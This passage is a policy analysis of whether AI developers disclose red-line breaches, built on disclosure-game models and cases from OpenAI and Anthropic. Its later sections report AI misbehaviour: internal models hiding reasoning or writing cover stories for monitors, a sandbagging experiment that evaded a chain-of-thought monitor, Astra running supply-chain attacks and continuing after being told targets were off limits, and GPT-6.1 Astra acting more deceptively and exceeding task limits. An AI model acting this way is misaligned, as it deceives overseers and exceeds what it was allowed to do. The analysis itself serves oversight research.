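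Audiences are also less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* describes laboratory experiments in which one player could reveal information to another or withhold it. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld less favourable information, and receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Outsiders get little feedback about unreleased AI models, because they seldom learn afterwards what models a silent company had.

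### Two audiences

In the disclosure models discussed so far, everyone agrees on what good news is. But a highly capable AI model is good news to a developer's investors and may be bad news to a regulator. If the developer stays silent, an investor who reads the silence as bad news suspects a weak model, while a regulator who reads it that way worries about a strong one.

In *Silence is Safest* (2018), a summary of their research for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Philip Bond and Yao Zeng explain that a company may stay silent if it dislikes risk and doesn't know which kind of audience it faces. Disclosing an extreme result is a gamble because it would delight one kind of audience and alarm the other. Companies with middling results disclose them, but if all those with extreme results stay silent, outsiders value the silent companies at roughly the average, which is safer for them.

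Bond and Zeng cite two studies that found similar patterns. Top business schools were the least likely to publicise their rankings, and mid-ranked schools were the most likely. The highest-rated restaurants tended not to display their hygiene ratings. A famous school may have no need to boast, so these patterns don't show that the schools or restaurants feared anyone. A leading AI company could also have no need to boast.

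An AI developer's situation differs from Bond and Zeng's model because a public announcement reaches investors and regulators at once, and the developer knows this. A large enough penalty from one of these audiences is enough to keep the developer silent, even if it isn't averse to risk.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Each developer has an internal model whose capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The developer knows the exact figure and wants outsiders' estimate of it to be high, perhaps because that estimate affects its share price. It can stay silent or reveal the true figure at a cost of 0.1. Outsiders know all this except the figure itself, and they draw the correct conclusions from silence.

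With no red line, the threshold is twice the cost, so every developer above 0.2 speaks. The silent ones are all weak.

Now draw a red line at 0.8, which puts 20 per cent of developers over it, and add a cost of 0.5 for any developer that outsiders know to be over the line. Suppose that all of those developers fall silent, along with everyone below some new threshold *t*. The silent group then has two parts, one between 0 and *t* and one between 0.8 and 1, where the average is 0.9. The developer at the threshold is indifferent when

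*t* − 0.1 = (*t* × *t*/2 + 0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (*t* + 0.2).

This simplifies to *t*² + 0.2*t* − 0.4 = 0, which gives *t* ≈ 0.54. Outsiders estimate a silent developer's capability at about 0.44. The most capable developer would get 1 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.4 by announcing its system and about 0.44 by staying silent, so it stays silent, as does every other developer over the line.

Silent developers make up 74 per cent of the total (0.54 + 0.20), and about 27 per cent of them have crossed the red line (0.20 ÷ 0.74), compared with 20 per cent of all developers, so silence is now slight evidence of a breach. In the earlier formula, *s* is 1 because violators always keep quiet. Compliant developers keep quiet only about two-thirds of the time, since those between 0.54 and 0.8 speak to show what they have.

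The violators' silence also gives weaker developers less reason to announce. Without the red line, a developer at 0.4 would have announced its model, because outsiders would otherwise have assumed it was one of the weakest. With the red line, some very strong models also go unannounced, so outsiders think better of any unannounced model, and the developer stays silent and saves the 0.1.

The same numbers allow a second stable outcome, in which every developer above 0.2 speaks, including the violators. If outsiders expect only weak developers to stay silent, they estimate a silent developer's capability at 0.1. A developer at 0.81 then gets 0.21 by confessing and 0.1 by staying silent, so it confesses. Which outcome occurs depends on what outsiders expect from a silent developer. The outcome with silent violators seems more realistic to me for a leading AI company, because its released products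 already show that it is strong and few people would take a quiet year as proof of weakness.

Whether violators speak also depends on the size of the penalty for a known breach. If it were below about 0.46, the only possible outcome would be that they speak, and if it were above 0.6, the only one would be that they stay silent. So if a government raised the penalty from 0.4 to 0.7, violators would all stay silent instead of all confessing. The example takes each developer's capability as given, so it leaves out deterrence. A heavier penalty might persuade some developers not to cross the line at all, but it would also make the remaining breaches harder to see, much as the prison sentences in Shenzhen gave other scientists a reason to keep quiet.

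### If silence is risky too

The result depends on a developer being able to avoid punishment by staying silent. This assumes that outsiders punish only breaches they know about and that nobody else reveals the breach. The table shows what happens when these and other assumptions change. In every row except the first, the developer loses 0.5 if a breach becomes known.

| Assumption | Who stays silent | Share of silent developers over the line |
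|---|---|---|
| No penalty for a breach | Below 0.2 | 0% |
| Penalty only for a known breach | Below 0.54 and above 0.8 | 27% |
| Outsiders draw no conclusion from silence | Below 0.6 and above 0.8 | 25% |
| Outsiders penalise suspicion in proportion | Below 0.2 | 0% |
| Silence itself costs 0.1 | Nobody | None silent |
| Half of all hidden breaches come to light | Below 0.45, and undiscovered developers above 0.8 | 18% |

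The outsiders in the third row are an extreme version of the trusting audience in the experiments. They still assume that a silent developer is average and has a 20 per cent chance of having crossed the red line, when the true figure is 25 per cent.

The fourth row shows the effect of a lower standard of proof. If a silent developer with a 27 per cent chance of being in breach received 27 per cent of the penalty, or about 0.135, silence would be worth only about 0.31. The most capable developer would then prefer to speak and get 0.4. Once it did, the average of the silent group would fall, others would follow, and eventually every violator would speak. Investors can behave like this because they are free to value a company less on suspicion alone. Courts and regulators usually need evidence, which benefits a violator who stays silent.

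A flat penalty for silence also works in the example, and one as small as 0.1 makes every developer disclose. It has to apply to all developers, including those with nothing to report, because outsiders cannot tell them from violators. It also has to grow with the penalty for the breach. If the penalty for a known breach were 1 instead of 0.5, the penalty for silence would also have to reach 1 before violators disclosed. At 0.9, violators would stay silent but almost everyone else would disclose. That would still help an inspector decide where to look, because 91 per cent of the silent developers would have crossed a red line.

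All of this assumes that developers tell the truth when they make announcements. Dye's 1986 theory also assumes that outsiders can verify those announcements. If they can't, a violator who has to report may file a reassuring report, and outsiders would learn nothing from a duty to report.

In the last row, half of the violators who stay silent are found out anyway, through a leak or an investigation, and outsiders learn what their models can do. This doesn't make any of them speak, because they lose the same 0.5 if they are found out as if they confess, and by staying silent they might get away with it. But silence becomes more reassuring, because only 18 per cent of the developers about whom nothing has come out are over the line, slightly fewer than the 20 per cent among all developers. An added penalty for concealment would change the violators' choice. In this example, an extra 0.05 for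 those who are caught is just enough to make the most capable developers speak first.

Research on ordinary companies suggests that they disclose more when outsiders might find out anyway. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, found in a theoretical model that companies withhold less when investors are more likely to learn that a company has news. A rumour that a new model exists could therefore prompt its developer to talk about it, even if the rumour gives no details. Ebert, Schäfer and Schneider (2022) describe managers who disclose private information to pre-empt a leak. Both effects depend on the chance that outsiders will find out, and Kwon and Casper think insiders may be the only reliable source on violations inside AI companies. They therefore consider whistleblower protection essential to enforcement.

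The threat of new rules can also make companies more open. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) shows in a model that companies threatened with stricter disclosure rules volunteer more information, but mostly just enough to avoid the rules. In many cases they avoid the rules only if some companies disclose more than others, so each has a reason to leave the extra disclosure to a competitor. An AI developer in this position would publish whatever satisfies legislators, but reporting that its model had crossed a red line would be more likely to bring on new rules than to prevent them.

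## When developers publicise models they have not released

A lot of evidence contradicts Premise 4, that developers gain little by announcing capability they have not released. Since mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly publicised models that nobody outside the companies could buy, sometimes within days of a result. They also appear to spend heavily on such results. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* relays BBC estimates that AI companies are putting tens of millions of dollars of computing power into famous mathematical problems. The companies also learn about their models from these attempts, but they would be unlikely to spend so much if they expected nothing from the publicity.

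### From the Olympiad to Navier–Stokes

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly six-problem contest for school students. In July 2025 Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's problems, enough for a gold medal. Three former medallists engaged by OpenAI graded the answers. OpenAI also posted the model's proofs, so any mathematician could check the reasoning, but not the conditions under which the model had produced it. Members of the team told Scientific American that they had let the model think for hours towards the end of the project, with surprising gains.

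In a post reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, another OpenAI researcher presented the announcement of the result as an exception to the usual delay. The researcher wrote that people at a frontier company usually know what the best models can do "months before anyone else", but that this result was so new that it surprised many of OpenAI's own staff.

OpenAI made more announcements of this kind in 2026. In February it ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by outside mathematicians, and published the attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). At the start of August it published ten results on long-standing problems, which it credited to "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about a month later.

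The boldest claim came on 8 September, five days after that release began, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars each since 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wondered whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow could grow without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's proof, this can happen, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The company credited a model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra".

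OpenAI had been training that model only since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. The group of agents that succeeded, with about 10,000 working at once, found the solution on 5 September, after 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the argument into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The public heard about the model 11 days after its training began, while training was still under way. General-purpose models have usually been released several months after training.

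Outsiders could examine the written proof and the Lean code, but it was harder for them to find out how OpenAI had produced them. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent almost a year on related problems with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and they had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Buckmaster asked OpenAI when it had sent its first prompt and whether the model had trained on those Codex sessions. According to his account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, he got a delayed answer to the first question and none to the second.

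In its post, OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. The company thinks it unlikely, but "cannot rule out", that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) treats the dispute as a test of whether researchers can safely use these companies' tools for unpublished work. Only OpenAI can check what went into the model, although anyone with enough computing power can check the Lean proof. Globes, citing the BBC, reported that as of early December mathematicians had less confidence in this proof than in Anthropic's later one on the Riemann hypothesis.

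On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). One result was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, called it "a colossal shock" in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

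### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some easily described ones, lie on a single line. The positions of the zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Anthropic first publicised work related to this problem on 10 August 2026. Its *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6 per cent to at least 67.2 per cent. Two Anthropic mathematicians validated the paper, two outside experts examined it at short notice, and the proof passed a standard Lean check. James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American (*No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math*) that the problem had needed a real new idea, which this result seemed to provide.

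The full proof followed three months later, and Anthropic did not announce it. Alpöge, one of the two in-house mathematicians who had validated the August result, posted a four-page note on his personal website on 20 November, with about 17 million lines of Lean code. He wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes the model as an unreleased "research" version of Claude. It may be the August version or a later one.

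Checking went quickly because people can verify a Lean proof without trusting its author. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel tests every step against basic logical rules, and that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. The kernel cannot check whether the theorem in the file is the famous one, so people also had to compare the statement with the accepted definition.

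On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization, a non-profit that develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintains its library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof. Both have funding from outside the AI companies. According to the Lean organisation, the financier Alex Gerko gave them 10 million dollars in 2025, which they split equally. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the checking programs have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a wrong argument.

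All 175,187 modules of the code compiled without errors, and independent checkers accepted the whole proof. On 22 November, though, Lean's official kernel was still rechecking the complete export and an end-to-end check was still running, according to the Russian report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that within about a week one team had compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines and judged it correct.

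By early December the proof's correctness was about as certain as machines can make it, but Maynard told the BBC that no human yet fully understood it. The Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The account of how Alpöge and Claude worked is much harder to check than the proof. Several newspapers repeated his description of a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages, and he later apologised for a joke about that figure, according to IBTimes Australia.

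### What the publicity was for

Some of these announcements advertised products. When OpenAI published the ten results in August, it named Astra as its next major model, and customers could soon buy it. The company also wrote that the Navier–Stokes result should show the world "what to expect from upcoming models". If a launch is close, announcing the model early brings much the same reward as the launch. This explanation fits the Olympiad model less well because OpenAI did not plan to release it for months. Announcing it raised OpenAI's standing and probably helped with recruiting.

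Competition for credit can lead developers to announce results quickly. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort because of a rumour about rivals, and when it finished, it offered Alpöge and Buckmaster a simultaneous release. Mathematicians credit whoever publishes first, as biologists might have credited He Jiankui. A company that waited six months to mention its proof could have lost all the credit.

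It is less clear what Anthropic gained from investors. Alpöge found the Riemann proof late on Sunday, 15 November, and messaged the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask whether he could announce it. Anthropic's shares began trading that Thursday, in an offering that raised a record 81 billion dollars, and Alpöge's note appeared on the Friday. He wrote that there was "a constraint to respect" and that the company's leadership shared his view of how to proceed, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He did not explain the constraint, but it could have been the rules on what a company may say around a share offering.

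The note came out after the offering, so it cannot have helped sell those shares, although it may have supported their price later. TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem* quotes Alpöge calling the timing "horrible" and rejecting the cynical reading of it as false. The company declined to comment for Eisenstadt and Metz's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, but Alpöge was eager to speak and wrote, "I just could not live if I waited even longer." Premise 4 treats a developer as a single actor with one set of incentives. However, an employee who has solved a problem he has cared about since childhood may want publicity more than his employer does, and the employer may not want to refuse him.

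Developers also use these results to influence policy. OpenAI ended its Navier–Stokes post by writing that its mission may require "more deliberate choices about the pace of progress", and in November it published its perplexity figures with a proposal for limits on development. Evidence of a startling unreleased model makes such an appeal more persuasive and gives the company that owns the model a larger part in the discussion.

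### Why mathematics is easy to announce

These cases refute premise 4 as stated. Its defenders can reply that developers disclose selectively, and may publicise a theorem while keeping quiet about a forbidden ability.

Developers' incentives give the reply some support, because a mathematical proof is easy to believe and revealing it carries little risk to the developer. Outsiders can verify the proof without access to the model. Rivals learn the theorem but little about the training that made it possible, and no regulator punishes a company for proving a theorem.

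Developers have much less reason to announce a forbidden ability. To show that a model can design a dangerous pathogen, a developer would have to reveal the design or ask outsiders to take its word, and a regulator might treat the admission as evidence of a breach. A company that wants attention could therefore sensibly announce the proof and keep quiet about the same model's ability to design a pathogen.

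An observer who overlooks this difference could greatly underestimate the chance of a violation. In the earlier example, silence lowered that chance from 20 per cent to 2 per cent if violators rarely kept quiet, but only to 18 per cent if they usually did. An observer who judges a developer by how freely it talks about mathematics would settle on 2 per cent, when 18 per cent may be closer to the truth.

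### What was published and what a red line would need

Anyone enforcing a red line would want to know when a model first crossed it, what the developer used the model for, and what went wrong. The table shows how much of this the developers or their staff disclosed about four unreleased models.

| Model | Dates disclosed | Uses disclosed | Failures disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad model (OpenAI, July 2025) | A "brand new" result | Contest problems | One of six problems unsolved |
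| Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | Early version available to staff from 24 February | Work by staff, with an estimate of productivity | Bad behaviour by the model |
| Navier–Stokes model (OpenAI, September 2026) | Training from 28 August, proof on 5 September | Prize problems and other open problems | Other prize problems attempted before OpenAI moved the agents |
| Research Claude (Anthropic, August 2026) | Result published 10 August | An attempt on the Riemann hypothesis | 650 ideas that did not work |

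OpenAI's dates for the Navier–Stokes model are the fullest, and they show that a developer can give a detailed timeline when it wants to. But even with better reporting, the date of a proof, or of a successful test for a forbidden ability, may be later than the date the model gained the ability. OpenAI learned that its model could solve the problem only after a rumour prompted it to try. Without the rumour, the model might have had the ability for weeks before anyone, including OpenAI, knew. During the effort, OpenAI also replaced the model with a version that had trained for longer, so it isn't obvious which version first had the ability.

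OpenAI disclosed less about what else the model could do. Its post says that the model performed at an unprecedented level on the company's benchmarks, "including mathematics", but reports no result from any other field. It also says that OpenAI kept the same strict safeguards as in its other frontier evaluations, including monitoring and isolation, but gives no evidence that would let readers check this. The proof doesn't show whether a model that can coordinate 10,000 copies of itself for 88 hours on a hard problem is also very good at breaking into computer systems.

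Failures are the least complete part of the record. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* reports that Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, has complained that AI companies rarely disclose the approaches that failed. For the August results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens at roughly 2,000 dollars, which Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, understands as the cost of each problem. He points out that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent that much on without finding a solution. If there were 90 of them (an invented number) in addition to the ten it solved, the model would have solved one problem in ten, and each solution would have cost 20,000 dollars.

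First Proof avoids this difficulty because outsiders chose the ten problems and OpenAI attempted them all. Anthropic's account of its 650 failed ideas is also more candid than usual. Anthropic also reported that 30 of the roughly 60 copies of Claude in the later session had tried to develop new ideas without success. But these are failures at mathematics, and judging whether a red line has been crossed requires information about other failures, such as a model getting around its safeguards or deceiving the people testing it.

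More than two dozen employees familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI described such failures to Mills for her article of 24 November. They said that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the released ones and that the companies had found them difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some also said that the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. This bears directly on the last of the Beijing red lines, which concerns systems that consistently mislead their designers. Anonymous accounts can't establish how often this happened or whether it crossed that line. But they were how the public learned of these problems, in the same week that newspapers celebrated the Riemann proof.

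An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may hold models back even when this costs it money. OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. These statements discuss risk in general terms. To tell whether a red line has been crossed, it would help to know which model misbehaved, when, and what it was doing at the time.

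### Mythos Preview as the hard case

Anthropic publicised the dangers of Claude Mythos Preview as well as its achievements. It announced the model in April 2026, after a leak in March had revealed its existence. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, so that defenders could look for weaknesses in important software before attackers had a similar tool. It also published a system card of more than 240 pages, in which it volunteered that the model had dangerous capabilities and had sometimes behaved badly.

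Outsiders could check part of this. METR had tested an early version in March, and the partners could try the model for themselves. Anthropic provided more evidence in late July, when it published weaknesses it had found in cryptographic algorithms with Mythos Preview, after spending $100,000 on tokens, according to Willison. One attack significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and another is a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Cryptographers can check an attack much as mathematicians check a proof. Developers can therefore demonstrate some dangerous abilities publicly, and doing so can help defenders.

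Anthropic gained a reputation for responsibility, and its warnings about AI became more credible because it now had an example to point to. It would have had to disclose a good deal to the partners anyway, because they needed to know what the model could do to use it well.

Anthropic risked little by making this admission, which is the most important limit on the case as evidence. In April 2026 no binding red line forbade a company to have a model with these cyber capabilities, and no authority could rule that Mythos Preview had crossed one. In the worked example of a developer deciding whether to speak, violators confess when the penalty for a known breach is small and stay silent when it is large. Anthropic's behaviour is consistent with the prediction for small penalties, but it can't test the prediction for large ones. Perhaps the company would have published the same card even if the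 consequence had been an order to delete the model, but no developer has yet had to make that choice.

The card was also late for enforcement purposes. According to Anthropic's documentation for the model, staff could use the first early version from 24 February 2026, about six weeks before the public announcement. That date alone doesn't show when the model first had its dangerous abilities. Even a 240-page card could omit the one test that mattered, although Anthropic's willingness to include embarrassing results makes a deliberate omission less likely.

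The announcement of Mythos Preview still rules out the strongest version of the reply, that developers disclose only what flatters them. At least one developer has announced dangerous abilities in a model the public could not use, when it saw a benefit and faced no penalty for doing so.

### A narrower premise

Premise 4 should therefore drop the claim that developers gain little by announcing unreleased capability. A more defensible version is this:

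*Developers often gain by publicising unreleased models, but they choose which facts to publish and when. They have much less to gain, and may have a lot to lose, by reporting that a model has crossed a red line that carries a penalty.*

The narrower premise still supports the argument about silence, as long as the silence is about the forbidden ability itself. Publicity on other subjects should therefore reassure nobody, since a company may publish 722 manuscripts without disclosing whether its model can copy itself.

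When OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, it also let every government know that it had a model stronger than anything on sale, that the model was still in training, and that OpenAI could run thousands of copies of it at once. This information did not show whether the model had crossed a red line, but an inspector with the power to ask would have known which model to ask about.

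## What a launch or a benchmark score can show about a crossed line

Few outsiders can question a developer about an unreleased model. Most have to wait for a launch, then use it and the accompanying system card and benchmark scores to judge whether a red line has been crossed. This evidence can miss a crossing, suggest one that didn't happen, or arrive too late to help. How unreliable it is depends on what the red line forbids.

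### Capability, behaviour and use

A red line may limit what a model can do, how it behaves, or what people do with it.

A launch shows most about a model's capabilities, because thousands of customers can try the model, publish what they find, and perhaps discover an ability that the developer's tests missed. It shows less about the model's behaviour, which may be different in training or research, where the model has other tools and instructions. It may show nothing about how the company uses the model internally.

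Suppose a red line bans letting AI improve itself without human control. A developer would cross it by letting a model redesign the training method for its successor, run the experiments and start the training run without anyone approving any of these steps. The developer could do this using only its own computers, code and data. If the successor later went on sale, customers would see a better model, but careful work by people could also have produced that improvement.

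Published test results don't settle whether the line has been crossed either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra stayed below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Astra scored 78 per cent on a test using 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Another test asked it to write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware. Outsiders can't repeat these tests without OpenAI's experiments and chips. More importantly, the tests measure ability and don't record whether a person approved the changes that a model made to its successor, and the ban depends on that approval.

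### METR's case against waiting for release

In January 2025, METR argued generally against relying on release in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Many developers' safety policies at the time focused on *pre-deployment testing*, which means checking a model before the public gets it. Testing before release suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, such as cars and drugs. But an AI model can endanger the public while its developer is only storing it or using it internally.

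METR describes three ways this could happen. Thieves could steal the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and anyone would need to run the model. Employees could misuse the model in secret. Or the model could pursue goals its developer never intended, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to computers outside the company. This could begin during training. Testing the model just before release would be too late for all three.

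In a footnote, METR adds that training is harder to reverse than use. A company can end the risks from using a model by taking it off sale or stopping its staff from using it. If the company stops training, someone can still steal the weights. Breaching a ban on developing a model is therefore harder to undo than breaching a ban on selling one.

METR still thinks pre-deployment testing is probably necessary, but it wants developers to test earlier as well, at the latest before widespread internal use. It also wants them to monitor that use and disclose how they will handle dangerous capabilities in unreleased models. It concedes that secrecy offers some protection.

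The argument applies even more strongly to outsiders who wait for a launch. A developer that tests its model just before release at least learns the result then, while the public learns it only when the developer publishes it.

Developers have since accepted part of METR's argument. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies. All twelve include safeguards for deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches the next level, Critical, needs them during development too, "irrespective of deployment plans". These policies specify when a company should act, but the public still has to find out whether the company has reached that point.

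### GPT-6 Astra, date by date

GPT-6 Astra is a useful test case because OpenAI had defined its Critical threshold for cybersecurity in advance and dated its statements about the model. A model meets the threshold if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many *hardened* (specially protected) real-world critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

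The threshold is a stated limit on capability, and OpenAI reported when it thought a model had crossed it. It isn't strictly a red line, though, because OpenAI may build and sell a model that crosses it if the safeguards are good enough.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI made public | What outsiders still could not know |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical | Test scores, or when the ability first appeared |
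| 1 September | Astra meets the threshold; first scores and examples | The full system card, or how the model performs in customers' hands |
| 3 September | System card; rollout begins with selected organisations | Which browser and operating system Astra had attacked |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the statement of 7 August, says the company had reached its conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave Axios the news first. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the public learned of the conclusion within about a day, 27 days before the launch.

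Outsiders could check little of the warning, because OpenAI published no scores and government agencies and safety organisations had yet to test the model. The company said it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, so its staff had evidently been doing such work. About a week earlier, it had publicised Astra's mathematical results, which did not indicate what the model could do to a browser.

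On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described its evidence as preliminary. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it dropped that qualification and named Astra as the first model it had placed at the Critical level. In one test, Astra had found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. OpenAI also held a press briefing on 1 September, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes OpenAI vice-president Amelia Glaese on the model's ability to attack well-protected systems unaided.

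The launch on 3 September added detail. According to the system card, Astra needed 29 hours to break into a browser, but experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI withheld the products' names because some users might not yet have installed fixes. That is a good reason, but without the names, outsiders can't repeat the tests.

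The card also includes results from Irregular, an outside security company. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The threshold refers to hardened systems, so Irregular's results alone would not have shown that Astra had crossed it. The decision relied heavily on tests that only OpenAI had run. OpenAI may still have been right, because it gave Astra many hours and up to 64 helper agents, and Irregular may have tested under different conditions.

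The launch was therefore the last of these sources to provide the news. Anyone watching only for launches would have learned about the crossing two days after OpenAI confirmed it and almost four weeks after OpenAI first raised the possibility. They might have waited even longer to try the model, because only selected organisations had access at first.

Fortune (2026) describes Astra as the first model OpenAI *plans to release* that meets the threshold, which leaves open whether an unreleased model met it earlier. The same article mentions another model, unnamed and unreleased, that OpenAI had deactivated after a security incident. The first model a company places at a level may not be the first that was capable enough to belong there.

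### What scores hide

With default access, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to write a demonstration attack, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 5 per cent. These figures mostly measure how often each model refuses, but someone who had only the product might have concluded that Astra was worse at cyberattacks. Under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for approved security work, Astra completed 92 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 90 per cent.

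The way an examiner counts refusals can also move a score across a threshold. On a 60-question test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, OpenAI uses the experts' score of 80 per cent as its threshold. Astra scored 63 per cent, or 90 per cent if every refusal counts as a correct answer, which is how OpenAI gets a cautious upper estimate.

Scores can also be too high. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks using 41 known flaws in V8, Google's JavaScript engine. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of these flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one from memory instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. A perfect score also leaves no room for a much stronger model to score higher.

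A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its chain of thought caught fewer than 11 per cent of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it would sandbag unprompted.

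The finding, which OpenAI disclosed on launch day in *Safety overview* (2026), still bears on the Beijing line against systems that can consistently mislead their designers about their capabilities. But the Beijing statement doesn't specify how often a model must succeed, or against which monitors, to cross the line. The launch gave outsiders relevant evidence, but nobody was responsible for deciding whether it amounted to a breach.

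A high score on a sound test shows that a model has an ability, but a low score doesn't show that the model lacks it. As OpenAI acknowledges in its card, better prompting or more training might bring the ability out.

Behaviour is harder to score because the result depends on the situation the testers invent. OpenAI gave its models very difficult hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, got the opposite ranking from a different simulation. Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some runs Astra continued after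 the testers told it that such targets were off limits.

AISI cautioned that OpenAI's standard safeguards were off and that Astra may have realised it was in a simulation. Even so, OpenAI's test on its own made Astra look much better behaved than its predecessor, while AISI's made it look much worse. Six days after the launch, OpenAI said in an amended system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

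### Models that never launch

All of this concerns a model that OpenAI did release. If developers hold back their most dangerous models, the public will see a safer group of models than the developers have built, which statisticians call a *selection effect*.

In an invented example, a developer trains 100 models, and 20 of them cross a red line on behaviour. Its safety tests flag 16 of those 20 and wrongly flag 4 of the other 80. The developer holds back every flagged model.

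| | Models | Over the line | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Held back | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| All | 100 | 20 | 20% |

Someone who studied only the released models would conclude that one in twenty models crosses the line, when the true figure is one in five. If the tests were perfect, no released model would cross the line, and the developer would appear never to have built one that did. A company's launches therefore reveal less about what it has trained as its safety tests improve.

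In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because internal tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes exceeded the limits of its task, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, though Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original report did not identify them.

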